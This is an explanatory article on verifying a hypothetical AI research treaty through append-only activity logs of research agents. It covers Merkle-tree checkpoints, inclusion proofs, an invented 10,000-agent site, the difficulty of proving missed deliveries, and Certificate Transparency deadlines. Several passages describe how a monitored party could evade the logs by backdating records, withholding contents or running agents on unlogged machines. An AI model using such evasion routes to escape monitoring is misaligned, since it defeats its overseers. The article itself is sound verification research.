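# Missing and late records in AI treaty activity logs: publication deadlines, outages and penalties

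## Activity logs and what an AI treaty would require a party to publish

An activity log is a record of what AI agents, and the computers running them, have done. It is append-only, which means the operator can add entries at the end but cannot alter or delete earlier ones without leaving a trace. AI agents are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. They write code, run it, read the results and choose the next step. Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have proposed keeping such logs where AI systems do AI research, and opening them to a verifier, which could be an international agency, another party to the treaty, or both. The monitored party is the state that must provide the log, or the laboratory under its jurisdiction.

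For research agents, the log would record each job an agent starts, each piece of code it runs and each experiment it launches, along with the computing time these take. In *Mandato* (2026), a technical design for agent logs, one entry can include the time, the agent's request to a tool, a reference to the permission the agent acted under, the outcome, and a trace of the checks the system ran on the request.

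### Why limits on AI research call for records

Proposals for AI treaties usually start with chips, which are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers. Research is harder to trace. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that chip controls alone would not be enough, because better algorithms and data would keep improving AI on the remaining hardware. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models from 2024, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common data-center chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

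AI systems are also taking over much of this research from people. Frontier companies are automating the work of their own engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Anyone can copy an AI system, and verifiers would find a copy on private hardware harder to detect than a human researcher. But close monitoring of software, such as logging every command an agent issues, meets fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

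### Checkpoints and proofs in a four-record log

A log on the monitored party's own machines is of little use if the party can edit it unnoticed. The remedy starts with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can serve as the file's fingerprint.

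Take a log with four records. In record 1 an agent starts a job. In record 2 it runs a training script, and in record 3 it launches an experiment on 64 chips. Record 4 notes that the experiment used 96 chip-hours. The log software hashes each record, which gives h1 to h4, then hashes these values in pairs, and goes on until one value remains:

```
              root = H(h12, h34)
              /                \
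     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /       \            /       \
      h1       h2          h3       h4
      |        |           |        |
  record 1  record 2   record 3  record 4
```

This structure is a Merkle tree. The *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, also computes each parent's value by hashing its two children's values together. The root therefore depends on every character of every record. The monitored party signs the root together with the date and the number of records. This signed summary, called a checkpoint, fixes the log's whole contents up to that moment. In Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, a checkpoint is called a signed tree head.

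An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the log. Suppose the verifier has record 3 and the checkpoint. The party sends two more values, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, record 3 is in the log, and the verifier does not need to see the other three records.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Suppose the party published an earlier checkpoint when the log held three records, with the root H(h12, h3). To link it to the new checkpoint, the party sends h12, h3 and h4. The verifier rebuilds the old root from the first two values and the new root from all three. Since h12 and h3 go into both roots, the first three records are unchanged and record 4 is the only addition.

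If the party later changes the number of chips in record 3 from 64 to 6, h3 changes, and so do h34 and the root. The verifier still holds the signed checkpoint with the old root, and the party has no set of values that leads to both roots. To produce one, it would have to find two different records with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

A treaty log can grow very large because its proofs stay small. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies logs in the style of Certificate Transparency to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency covers billions of certificates.

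The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda defines a transparency log as both append-only and globally consistent, meaning that everyone sees the same list. The need for consistency is a reason for a treaty to require parties to publish checkpoints rather than send them privately to each verifier. A party that sent them privately could keep two logs, each append-only, and show different logs to different verifiers.

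### What the proofs leave open

The protection begins only at publication. Until a checkpoint leaves the site, the party can rewrite its records and compute a new tree in moments, and longer intervals between checkpoints give it more time to do so. A checkpoint that reaches the verifier at 12:10 shows that the records it covers existed by then, but not that they are true or that the party wrote them when it says it did. *Mandato* addresses part of this problem by having an outside service timestamp each checkpoint, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator for the date.

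The mathematics also does not ensure that every event enters the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for long-running agents, promises that no one can modify, delete or reorder entries undetected. It lists completeness as a non-goal, since the recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator, but this can only cover the chain of records the system made. An agent on a machine outside the system adds nothing to that chain, so its activity leaves no gap for an auditor to find. Logs kept at declared sites therefore do not address secret data centers, which Scher regards as the hardest problem in verifying research limits.

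A separate weakness is that the verifier has nothing to compare if the party publishes no checkpoint. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) partly addresses this with receipts. When a log accepts a certificate, it signs a timestamp that serves as a promise to include the certificate by a deadline. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log has misbehaved. Receipts would work in a treaty only if someone outside the monitored party held them. Website owners and certificate issuers are outside the log and keep their own copies, whereas a monitored party's agents would be sending records to that party's own log.

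### What existing proposals say about logs

The closest proposal to an activity log is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), under logs of relevant AI activities. They propose storing the actions and observations of any AI system used to develop chips or algorithms where a trusted verifier can access them, to confirm that the system is not helping to break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They think minimal versions could come quickly, but making the logs robust and extending them to every running copy of a model would take longer and might require new hardware. The proposal sets no deadline for delivering a log and has no rule for periods without one.

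Scher's 2026 paper proposes that high-risk organizations keep an auditable record of code changes, computing workloads and meeting notes, and submit selected parts when inspectors ask. One variant is a cryptographically signed ledger of the organization's software. Scher considers this easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence, and suggests checking the records against things an outsider can see, such as product releases. The proposal sets no deadline for answering inspectors' requests. If a party must publish a checkpoint every ten minutes, a missed one shows up within ten minutes, but a gap in records submitted on request could go unnoticed until inspectors ask for the period it covers.

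Other proposals would log the activity of hardware instead of agents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that chips keep activity logs, which inspectors could analyze to check whether the owner is using the chips for the declared purposes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: chip-level traces, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It warns that a capable state could probably circumvent the layers that depend on hardware until research on them is much further along. A footnote adds that a party that refuses to cooperate could be presumed to have committed a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could define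 the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The footnote doesn't specify how long a party must stay silent before its silence counts as refusal.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the fullest political sketch. Daley imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which both sides declare any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to generate tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. The proposal covers training runs rather than research agents, but the same arrangements would work for both.

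Daley also explains that such an agreement could not demand everything at once, because each added measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value. A log of research agents would expose a great deal, since it amounts to a laboratory's notebook. A cryptographic checkpoint reveals almost nothing about the records it covers, so a party can publish checkpoints widely and often and release the contents later, to fewer readers. In *Mandato*, entries can carry the hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. The operator can disclose the value later, and the hash shows that it has not changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator open individual events.

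The sketches therefore describe most of the parts but give few of the numbers, which can be hard to agree on. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and no seismologist had derived either one. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category for which inspections mattered most. A deadline for checkpoints, or an allowance for missing ones, would also depend on how much doubt governments will accept, although engineering can narrow the range.

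### Where treaty talks stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty restricting automated AI research is in force, and no state has to give another an activity log. In a much more limited agreement after a September summit in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The plan for the dialogue, in Shenzhen, was to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such alerts would not give a verifier of research limits the continuous record of ordinary work it would need.

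Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns the use of force, not research. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

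People disagree about whether these talks should aim for limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The article objects that this treats a dialogue on reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. Others are also pressing for limits. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September a group of heads of state called for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use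 of recursive self improvement*, which urges governments to invest in verification hardware for a future deal that includes China and the United States.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) describes verification mechanisms of varying maturity and concludes that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements need further research and testing.

### An invented case: 10,000 research agents

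There is no treaty text to work from, so the standard example is invented. In it, a monitored party runs 10,000 research agents at one declared site and must give the verifier three things.

| Duty | Deadline | What the verifier can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a checkpoint | Every 10 minutes | Hold the party to everything in the log so far |
| Include each record in the log | Within 1 hour of the event | Obtain an inclusion proof for that record |
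| Give access to the record's contents | Within 30 days of the event | Read what the agent did and judge whether the treaty allows it |

Under the first two deadlines, if an agent launches an experiment at 12:03, the party must include the record by 13:03. The record may lawfully be missing from all six checkpoints between 12:10 and 13:00, but the 13:10 checkpoint must cover it. This delay gives the party's systems time to collect records from thousands of machines.

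The party publishes 144 checkpoints a day. If each agent writes one record a minute, every checkpoint covers 100,000 new records and a day's log holds 14.4 million. An inclusion proof for any one of them takes 24 hashes, which is a trivial amount of computation.

Each checkpoint covers a large amount of work. The site gets through about 1,670 agent-hours in ten minutes and 10,000 in an hour, which is more than a single agent could do running nonstop for a year. Because the contents can lag by 30 days, the verifier may at any moment hold fingerprints of up to 7.2 million agent-hours of research that it cannot yet read.

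## How records go missing and what can be proved

The verifier of the invented site depends on deliveries from the party it is checking. Those deliveries can fail in several ways, and the party can also keep work out of the log altogether. Five cases need separate treatment:

- Silence: no new checkpoint arrives.
- Lateness: the party adds a record to the log after its deadline.
- Omission: the party signs a receipt promising to log a record (an inclusion promise) and never logs it.
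- Withheld contents: the checkpoint arrives on time, but the party does not hand over the records behind it.
- Activity never recorded: agents do work that produces no record.

Silence, lateness, omission and withheld contents each leave a gap, meaning a period for which the verifier lacks checkpoints or records. A gap may be an outage, caused by a failure the party did not choose, or deliberate withholding. Before anyone can argue about the cause, the verifier has to prove that the gap happened to people who trust neither side, such as a third government deciding whether to back sanctions.

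### Faults that leave evidence

An attributable fault is a breach that leaves evidence any third party can check and only the accused could have produced. For instance, if a party signs two conflicting checkpoints for the same moment, anyone who holds both can prove that it cheated.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Its operators, called validators, deposit money as a stake. The heaviest punishment is for validators that sign contradictory votes or blocks, which lose a significant part of their stake and their place in the system. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, every offense punished this way involves a validator contradicting something it told the network earlier. Failing to send a message is not punished this way. Unlike a false statement, which carries the signature of whoever made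 it, a missing statement leaves no document behind.

Lateness can be almost as easy to prove as a contradiction. For example, the 13:10 checkpoint must cover the record of the experiment launched at 12:03. That checkpoint covers 7.9 million records, counting from midnight. The verifier later finds the record at position 9,050,000, which only the 15:10 checkpoint covers. The record carries the time 12:03, an inclusion proof shows its position, and a consistency proof links the two checkpoints. The party signed both checkpoints, so a third party can check the whole case without trusting the verifier. But the party's own software writes the time in the record, and if it writes 14:20 instead of 12:03, the late record appears to be on time.

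An inclusion promise makes this harder if the party must send it to someone outside as soon as the event happens, because that fixes the time before the party can reconsider. The promise also makes omission provable. Anyone with the full list of record hashes can rebuild the root of a later checkpoint and confirm that the promised record's hash is not in the list. At 32 bytes per hash, one day's list for the site is about 460 megabytes. Promises don't help with an experiment that the party meant to hide from the start, because the party would not issue one.

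When a party withholds a record's contents, its signed checkpoint still commits it to that particular record, so it cannot later say that no such record exists. But the verifier cannot prove that it asked for the record and got no answer. If the party sends an altered file, the hash will not match, but anyone could have made that file, so the verifier can prove it came from the party only if the party signed it.

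| Case | At the invented site | What the verifier sees | What would convince a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The 12:20 checkpoint does not arrive, leaving about 1,670 agent-hours uncovered | Nothing after 12:10 | Nothing the verifier holds; statements from other recipients, if most of them are honest |
| Lateness | The record of a 12:03 launch enters the log at 15:05 | A record too far down the log for its date | The record, its position and the signed checkpoints, if the record carries its true time |
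| Omission | The party promises at 12:03 to log a launch and never does | A promise with no matching record | The signed promise and the full list of hashes behind a later checkpoint |
| Withheld contents | The party has not handed over the record 30 days after the launch | A fingerprint of something it cannot read | The checkpoint, for the record's existence; nothing, for the refusal |
| Activity never recorded | Another 500 agents run on machines that keep no log | A punctual log with nothing missing | Evidence from outside the log |

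### How PeerReview separates proof from suspicion

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system that distinguishes proof from suspicion in networks of computers, called nodes, whose owners may not trust one another. They tested it on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data streams. Each node keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs short statements that commit it to the log's contents so far, much as a checkpoint does. Other nodes, acting as witnesses, fetch the log, replay the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software, and compare the results with the recorded outputs. This works only for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. AI agents often choose their output partly at random, so a treaty log would have to record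 those random choices to make replay possible.

When a node holds proof that another has misbehaved, it marks that node as "exposed", and the mark is permanent. A node that has failed to answer is only "suspected", and the suspicion ends when it answers. Suppose node A asks node B for part of its log and B does not reply. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A marks B as suspected and writes a challenge, which must contain enough evidence to show that B could answer if it were working correctly. Here the evidence is two statements signed by B, which prove that the log entries they refer to exist. If B had instead failed to acknowledge a message, the challenge would contain the message and A's signed commitment to having sent it.
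2. A sends the challenge to B's witnesses, and they forward it to B.
3. If B does not respond, the witnesses mark it as suspected too. Other nodes regularly collect open challenges from the witnesses, so they also come to suspect B.
4. Any correct node that hears from B in the meantime puts the open challenges to it. Correct nodes can refuse all other dealings with B until it complies.
5. Once B has answered every challenge validly, the others trust it again. If its answer conflicts with its own signed statements, they have proof of misbehavior and B is exposed.

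The procedure protects B as well as A. Correct nodes check the signatures in a challenge, so A cannot demand entries that never existed. If A complains about a message that B has already acknowledged, B settles the complaint by sending the acknowledgment again. Haeberlen and colleagues could therefore guarantee that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

PeerReview can give this guarantee because it does not punish delay. B can go silent for a week, answer, and return to good standing. At the invented site, a week of silence covers 1.68 million agent-hours, and the party could still rewrite the records of those hours. A treaty meant to cover them needs some consequence for a late answer, and therefore a way to determine who caused the delay.

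PeerReview lets nodes delete old log entries, though Haeberlen and colleagues think nodes should keep them for at least some months. A suspected node that stays silent until the entries expire may become trusted again. They reply that few nodes could tolerate being silent for that long, and that a human operator could cancel the identity of any node that had long been under suspicion. But a laboratory with something serious to hide might be willing to stay silent for a few months. A treaty could prevent this by forbidding a party to delete records while a challenge to them is open.

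### Why silence is hard to prove

PeerReview can establish only suspicion, not proof, because of a limit that applies to any network where messages can take any length of time to arrive. A verifier that hasn't received the 12:20 checkpoint by 12:30, or even by 18:00, can't tell whether the server is down or the message is still on its way.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982; journal version 1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a group of computers, some of them unreliable, that have to agree on a single yes or no. They showed that when message delays have no limit, every procedure for reaching agreement might run forever, even if only one computer is faulty. Roughly, the others can never be sure whether to wait for a silent computer or go on without it. The problem can be solved if delays have a known limit.

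Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), traced the difficulty to the lack of a reliable way to detect failures. They judged imperfect detectors by completeness (whether they eventually suspect every computer that has crashed) and accuracy (how far they avoid suspecting working ones). They proved that computers can reach agreement even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes. Such a system can tolerate wrong suspicions because it can easily drop them. Sanctions are much harder to reverse, so a treaty can allow suspicion to be raised early but should require better evidence for punishment.

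When drafters make silence after a publication deadline a breach, they are assuming a limit on delay. If the checkpoint must reach the verifier by 12:20, for example, they assume that a party that sends it on time will get it through. They could instead make the party responsible for arrival whatever the cause, so that even a cut cable would count as a breach. This fits with what Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest, that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. Someone would still have to establish that the checkpoint did not arrive, but the cause would matter only in deciding how severe the penalty should be.

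Blockchain researchers have the same problem. A validator can stall the ledger by not voting, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of a widely used family of blockchain protocols, explains that a withheld vote looks the same as one the network lost. Researchers have tried to specify exactly what one must assume to prove that a validator is at fault. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) defines a "certificate of guilt" for stalling, which is a message that nobody could obtain if the accused had behaved correctly, provided that the network kept to a stated pattern of delays and the number of faulty computers stayed under a limit. If the network did worse than assumed, someone may obtain a certificate against a computer that behaved correctly.

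The survey describes one such pattern, in which time is divided into rounds and, in most rounds within a given window, every message arrives within a fixed delay. A treaty could make a similar assumption, for example that the connection works in most of the ten-minute intervals in any hour. A party could then blame the network for one missed checkpoint, but not for all six in an hour. This assumption is much easier to defend than the assumption that the connection never fails.

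### Verifiers who deny receiving data

We have assumed so far that the verifier is honest, but in a treaty between rivals it might not be. A government that wants to leave the treaty or embarrass the other side could falsely claim that a checkpoint never arrived. The monitored party would then have to prove that it delivered the checkpoint.

Blockchain designers met this problem when they tried to let small devices use a ledger without downloading all of it. These devices, called light clients, download only a short header for each block of transactions. The header contains a root hash, which commits the block's producer to the transactions as a checkpoint would. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes how a dishonest producer could publish the header but withhold the transactions. Other computers then couldn't prove that a transaction was invalid,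 because they would need the missing data to build the proof. The producer can release the data long afterwards, when others have already relied on the block.

Raising an alarm about missing data is not enough, because nobody can prove that data is unavailable, as Feist (2019) explains in *Primer on data availability checks*. The producer can upload the data once the alarm has gone out. Anyone who checks after that finds the data in place and cannot tell whether the producer was late or the alarm was false.

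At the invented site, for example, the verifier might receive no checkpoint at 12:20 and complain at 12:25. The party could then publish a checkpoint at 12:30, date it 12:20, and claim that it had been there all along. A third government checking at 12:40 would find nothing wrong. It would see the same thing if the verifier had lied, so the late publication makes an honest complaint look false.

Feist, who credits Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin with a fuller description of the problem, concludes that one can punish neither side, and that alarms then become an easy way to overload the system. A treaty would face the same problem. If it penalized complaints that looked unfounded, a party could discredit an honest verifier by always publishing just after the complaint. If it penalized the party for every complaint, a hostile verifier could get the party penalized by making false complaints.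 If it did neither, a party could delay its records briefly without penalty whenever it wanted more time to edit them.

### What receipts, witnesses and public challenges can settle

Signed receipts guard against the simplest false denial, which is that a message never arrived. In PeerReview, a node that receives a message must return a signed acknowledgment showing that it has logged the message. If the verifier had to do the same, a party holding a receipt for the 12:20 checkpoint could disprove any later claim that the verifier never received it. The receipts would need little storage. Haeberlen and colleagues give the size of one signed statement as 156 bytes, so 144 receipts a day would take about 22 kilobytes, and a signed inclusion promise for each of the site's 14.4 million daily records would take about 2.2 gigabytes. But a dishonest verifier can refuse to sign, and then the party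 has to prove that a message is missing. PeerReview lets the sender take its case to the receiver's witnesses, so this remedy depends on third parties being available.

Sending each checkpoint to several recipients helps more. Suppose the party sends it to five, of whom at most two are dishonest, and the treaty counts a checkpoint as delivered when three have signed for it by the deadline. Two dishonest recipients cannot block an honest party, because the other three will sign, and they cannot cover for a silent party, because two signatures are not enough. Recipients can also sign statements that nothing has arrived. Three such statements mean that at least one honest recipient got nothing. If the treaty assumes a limit on delay, that is good evidence that the party did not send the checkpoint to everyone in time. It does not establish an attributable fault, because the recipients produced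 the evidence, not the accused. How much it proves depends on the assumptions about delay and honesty.

The arrangement fails when half of the recipients may be dishonest. With four recipients and two possible liars, an honest party can count on only two signatures, and two liars could supply as many for a party that sent nothing. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) proves a similar limit for the blockchains it studies. Once half or more of the validators may be dishonest, no procedure can reliably identify who caused a stall, even if every message arrives within a known time. If a treaty has only two members and each is the only recipient of the other's checkpoints, a dispute sets one government's word against the other's. They would need outside recipients, and a majority of those would have to be honest. For other kinds of fault, PeerReview needs only one honest witness to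 find the evidence and show it to the rest.

An alternative is a public board that everyone can read and nobody can backdate. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* notes that a timestamping service with unlimited storage would remove the limit, but that such a service amounts to a second secure blockchain, which one could use instead of the first. That defeats the purpose for a blockchain, but a board of this kind looks attractive for checkpoints, which are safe to publish widely. If the party had to post each checkpoint on a board run by neither side, any third party could see whether the 12:20 checkpoint was there at 12:20. The parties would still have to agree on the board and decide what happens if someone attacks it or cuts the site's connection to it.

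The contents of the records are too large and too sensitive to publish routinely, so the board would be used for them only in disputes. Tas and Boneh (2022), in *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees*, observe that withholding data is not a provable offense, and design a public challenge that makes it punishable. A client first asks privately for data that a committee of computers stores. If too few members reply in time, the client posts its request on a blockchain and pays a fee, which discourages frivolous complaints. Every member must then post its answer on the blockchain by a deadline, and a program there takes part or all of the deposit of any member that does not. An incorrect answer counts as no answer. If enough members answer for the client to get its data, the penalty for the others is kept to a minimum, so that a member whose machine has crashed does not lose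 much.

Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether the private request went unanswered. A party that faces a false complaint can answer in public, and a party that was withholding its answer has to give it or accept the penalty. The rule still assumes that anyone can post to the blockchain within a limited time, as Tas and Boneh state explicitly. This is the same assumption about delay as before, but it now applies to one public channel that outsiders can watch instead of a private line between two rivals.

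The comparison with a treaty is weak in two respects. The committee's members hold copies of the same data, so a client needs only some of them to answer. With 300,000 members and deposits of about $39,000 each, Tas and Boneh calculate that a briber would have to spend about $3.9 million per question to lower the chance of an answer from 100% to 99.9%. A research site's records may exist only at the site, and its owner, who alone chooses between disclosure and the penalty, might prefer to pay. Depositing encrypted copies with several custodians in advance would make the treaty's arrangement more like the committee's.

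The answers in a treaty would also be secret. The log could commit to encrypted records, so that everyone could check that the party had posted the right file, but only the verifier could read it. But a file of encrypted nonsense would pass that check, so the verifier would need a way to show others what it had decrypted.

Testing a random sample of the records takes less work and can still reveal withheld contents. If a party refuses to serve 1% of its records, 300 random requests will hit at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the same number of requests would almost certainly miss a single hidden record among the day's 14.4 million. Al-Bassam and colleagues deal with this by encoding the data so that a fraction of the pieces is enough to rebuild all of it. In the simplest version, any half is enough, so a producer has to withhold more than half of the pieces to hide a single transaction.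 It would then have about one chance in 10^30 of passing 100 random requests.

A producer can serve whatever the first clients ask for and refuse the rest. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore rely on many clients who pool what they receive and whose requests the producer cannot link to one another. A treaty would have a few known verifiers, so a party could answer all their test requests and still refuse when they asked for all the records.

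### Activity that never enters the log

Receipts and challenges work only when the verifier knows that something is due. If an experiment never entered the log, the verifier doesn't know to ask for its records. PeerReview has the same limit, as Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge. It detects a fault only if the fault affects a message that some correct node receives. If one faulty node sends another a message that would expose a fault, and neither reveals it, the rest of the network may never find out. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults to be of little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes appear to the correct ones to be behaving properly.

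This reasoning fails for a treaty on AI research. The forbidden work may consist entirely of messages between machines that the monitored party owns, and the harm comes from the work itself. Any of those machines could help hide what another did, so an honest witness has to be outside the party's control.

Haeberlen and colleagues mention a related difficulty with inputs from the physical world. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale, and one could catch the error only by checking other stations nearby or a satellite image. At a research site, the power meters and network taps that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe provide the equivalent check. If the log records 60,000 chip-hours in a day and the electricity used implies 75,000, the party has a gap of 15,000 to explain. The gap is only grounds for suspicion, since cooling faults or a badly calibrated meter could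 produce it, and it does not show what any extra computing was for.

Penalties for missing checkpoints are also less useful if a party has unlogged machines. Others would notice a missing checkpoint within minutes, but they may not notice an unlogged machine at all. A party that could either stop publishing or use unlogged machines would keep publishing on schedule and move the forbidden work to those machines. Harsher penalties for missing checkpoints would give it more reason to do so.

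## The maximum merge delay in Certificate Transparency

Under Certificate Transparency, browsers refuse any website certificate that arrives without a log operator's promise to record it, so an attacker gains little from a certificate that no log has accepted. The promise has a deadline, and engineers have argued in public for more than a decade about what counts as missing it.

### From certificate to promise

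When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to its cryptographic key. Hundreds of organizations called certificate authorities issue these files, and a false certificate from any one of them could let an attacker pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency makes certificates public in logs, so that the bank, or a monitoring service working for it, can find a false one and have it revoked. It does not stop an authority from issuing one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) gives the example of Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates were found in the logs.

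A certificate normally reaches a log as follows:

1. The authority sends the log a draft of the certificate, with a marker in it that makes browsers reject the draft.
2. The log returns a signed inclusion promise, the signed certificate timestamp (SCT). It identifies the log and gives the time, and the signature also covers the certificate's contents.
3. The authority copies the promise into the final certificate and hands that to the website.
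4. The browser checks the promises when it connects. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two, or three for a certificate valid for more than 180 days, from at least two log operators.
5. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs a checkpoint that covers it.

In the original design, step 5 can come hours after step 2. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification that most logs have followed, requires a log to return the promise immediately and to include the certificate within a fixed time afterwards, called the maximum merge delay (MMD). The specification doesn't set the length of the MMD. Logs conventionally chose 24 hours, which is also the longest that Apple accepts from logs of this kind.

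The delay exists so that websites can get certificates without waiting for the log. If a log signed one tree a day and the authority had to wait for it, a new site would wait 12 hours on average before it could go online, as the security blog Educated Guesswork explains. If the log instead promises to add the certificate later, the site can start at once. However, Laurie and colleagues note that an attacker can use a false certificate for as long as the MMD before anyone can find it in the log.

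Laurie and colleagues also require a log to produce, on request, a checkpoint no older than the MMD. If no certificates have arrived, the log signs the old root again with a new timestamp, so observers can distinguish an idle log from one that has stopped working. A treaty should copy this rule, so that a research site with no work running still publishes a checkpoint every ten minutes.

### When the clock stops

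The specification is less clear about what a log must have done by the deadline. In 2018 the operator DigiCert had trouble with its Yeti log after download requests jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000. The log had published checkpoints that covered its certificates in time, but some monitors could not download the certificates themselves, so it was unclear whether the log had missed its deadline.

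Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on the mailing list for log policy, showed that, depending on how a 24-hour deadline is worded, a log can meet it while the public waits almost 48 hours. Suppose a log promises at 0:00 to include a certificate. At 23:59 it signs a checkpoint that covers the certificate, but it doesn't publish the checkpoint until 47:58, when the checkpoint is still just under 24 hours old. The log has included the certificate within 24 hours and has never served a checkpoint older than that. A log could also sign a backdated checkpoint after an outage. Joyce concluded that the deadline should run until outsiders can fetch the checkpoint.

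The worst-case delay is the sum of the limit on inclusion and the limit on the age of the published checkpoint. For the hypothetical research site, which allows one hour for inclusion and ten minutes for checkpoint age, it would be 70 minutes if the treaty measured inclusion time only up to signature. The difference is small because checkpoints are frequent. A treaty with daily checkpoints would have the same problem as Certificate Transparency.

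Another participant, Alex Cohn, imagined a log that published every checkpoint and proof on time but returned an error to anyone who asked for the one certificate its operator wanted to hide. Joyce answered that Google downloads every entry and would notice, but conceded that its tool had not yet started downloading Yeti's. Andrew Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, proposed a simpler rule. Any period in which outsiders cannot retrieve a certificate older than the MMD would count as downtime, and logs are allowed to be down 1% of the time. The rule would apply whichever part of the log had failed, because the effect on monitors is the same. This would suit a treaty in one respect, since a verifier rarely knows which part of someone else's system has broken. But the rule would need changing for record contents, which the invented treaty lets the party withhold for 30 days.

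### How a promise exposes a missing certificate

Suppose a log with a 24-hour MMD signs a promise at noon on Monday to include a certificate. An auditor who holds the promise can take any checkpoint dated after noon on Tuesday and ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the auditor downloads the entries behind the checkpoint, rebuilds the root and shows that the certificate is absent. The fault is attributable to the log because it signed both the promise and the checkpoint.

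In practice, it is hard to get the promise to an auditor. Monitors read the log, so they do not see a certificate that is missing from it. The victim's browser has the promise, but asking the log for a proof would reveal which site the user was visiting. None of the browsers whose practice Treitz could establish makes this check itself.

Chrome's partial solution is SCT auditing. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a design for users who have agreed to share extra security data with Google. When such a user's browser encounters a new certificate, it randomly chooses whether to send the certificate and its promises to Google, which looks for the certificate in its own copies of the logs. The browser stores the decision, so at a sampling rate of one in ten, a user who visits 100 sites would report certificates from about ten of them, however often the user returned.

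Stark and Thompson list several ways around the system. An attacker can use a false certificate against only a few people, watch traffic to work out who has opted in and avoid them, or block the reports while the victim is on a network the attacker controls. They expected auditing to catch attacks on large numbers of people and logs that fail through accident or incompetence.

Treitz's analysis shows why auditing matters despite these gaps. Treitz used Tamarin, a program that tests protocol designs against an attacker who controls the network, to check whether Certificate Transparency can always identify everyone responsible, and no one innocent, when a browser accepts a false certificate. The basic system can do this only if the log is honest. Adding SCT auditing removes that condition, but adding gossip, in which users compare checkpoints, does not. Gossip exposes a log that shows different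 people different trees, but it can't reveal a certificate that the log left out of every copy, because the copies still agree. Verifiers of an AI treaty could likewise compare checkpoints every day and never learn of an omitted record.

### The backlog at Sabre 2025h1

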